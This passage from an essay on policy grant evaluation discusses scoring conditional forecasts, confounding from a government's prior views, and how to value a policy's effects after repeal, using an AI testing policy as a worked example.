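Founders Pledge makes forecasts about every charity it recommends and later scores those forecasts. Its forecasters are *well calibrated* if events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time. Policy evaluators could also score their forecasts of later outcomes, but they need two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it. Only one can be checked, because if a government adopts the policy, nobody learns what would have happened without it.

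Forecasting across many policies partly solves this problem. Before each decision, forecasters estimate the chance of some later outcome if the government adopts the policy and if it does not. Evaluators then score the "with" forecasts for policies that were adopted and the "without" forecasts for those that were not. Forecasters who do well on both deserve more trust when they estimate how much a policy changes the chance of the outcome.

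But even accurate forecasts can overstate a policy's effect. A government that adopts an AI testing policy probably already cares more about AI than one that rejects it, so it would be more likely to create a later programme even without the policy. Forecasters who know this will correctly predict more programmes after adoption than after rejection, but some of that difference comes from the government's existing concern about AI, not from the policy. The forecasting question should therefore compare adoption with a case where the same government, with the same views, narrowly fails to adopt the policy. Freitas-Groff used close referendums, which approximate this comparison, to study how long policies stay in place.

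### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody can observe the probability that a programme would have existed without an earlier policy. A critic may say that the formula makes a guess look like a measurement, and that leaving residual value out would be more honest.

A funder who ranks policies only by their value in force treats the residual value of each as zero, as if lasting benefits and harms always cancelled exactly. *Shallow report on diabetes mellitus type 2*, a cost-effectiveness study of health policies, discounts the benefits of a tax on sugary drinks for the chance that a government will reverse it. This is a sensible way to estimate the years in force, but an evaluator who makes no other adjustment assumes that people immediately return to their old consumption of sugary drinks when the tax ends and that no later government learns anything from it.

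A funder has to spend the money on something, and any choice will treat a policy's lasting effects as either large enough to matter or not. The critic could answer that declining to guess is different from guessing zero. That is true of beliefs, since someone can have no opinion about those effects, but it is less helpful to the funder.

Founders Pledge argues that ignorance should increase uncertainty and that uncertainty can itself be measured, so it rejects the claim that "you just can't put a number on it". But it also says that meaningful cost-effectiveness estimates are practically impossible in some areas, including risks to humanity's survival. In those areas, its researchers build the best case they can for a grant and then try to refute it. Much of AI policy falls into these areas, so the formula may be more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for producing a final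 figure.

Imprecise probabilities are a particular weakness of the formula because it subtracts one guess from another. In the worked example, an error of 5 percentage points in either of the two probabilities for the programme would change the programme's contribution by half. The error can be even larger for policy grants. Founders Pledge notes that mistaking a 0.001% chance of success for 1% would exaggerate a grant's expected value a thousandfold.

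It is reasonable to discount estimates with little evidence behind them. In the discussion of *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, one participant defended a strong preference for estimates backed by randomised trials over numbers that people have essentially made up. Another agreed that such discounts were reasonable, but distinguished them from objecting to numbers altogether. The discount has to apply to harms as well as benefits. In the worked example, halving both cuts the residual value from 2.5 to 1.25, while halving only the benefit cuts it to 0.5.

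Evaluators should also show how much the estimate changes under different guesses. If the programme's probability without the policy could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.58, the residual value ranges from 10.5 down to −0.7, and the policy's total value from 23 down to 11.8. A campaign that costs the equivalent of 10 units is worth funding anywhere in that range, and one that costs 25 never is. At a cost of 14, the 12.5 units the policy produces while in force don't justify the campaign by themselves. The decision then depends on the guess about what outlasts repeal, and the evaluator should tell the funder so.
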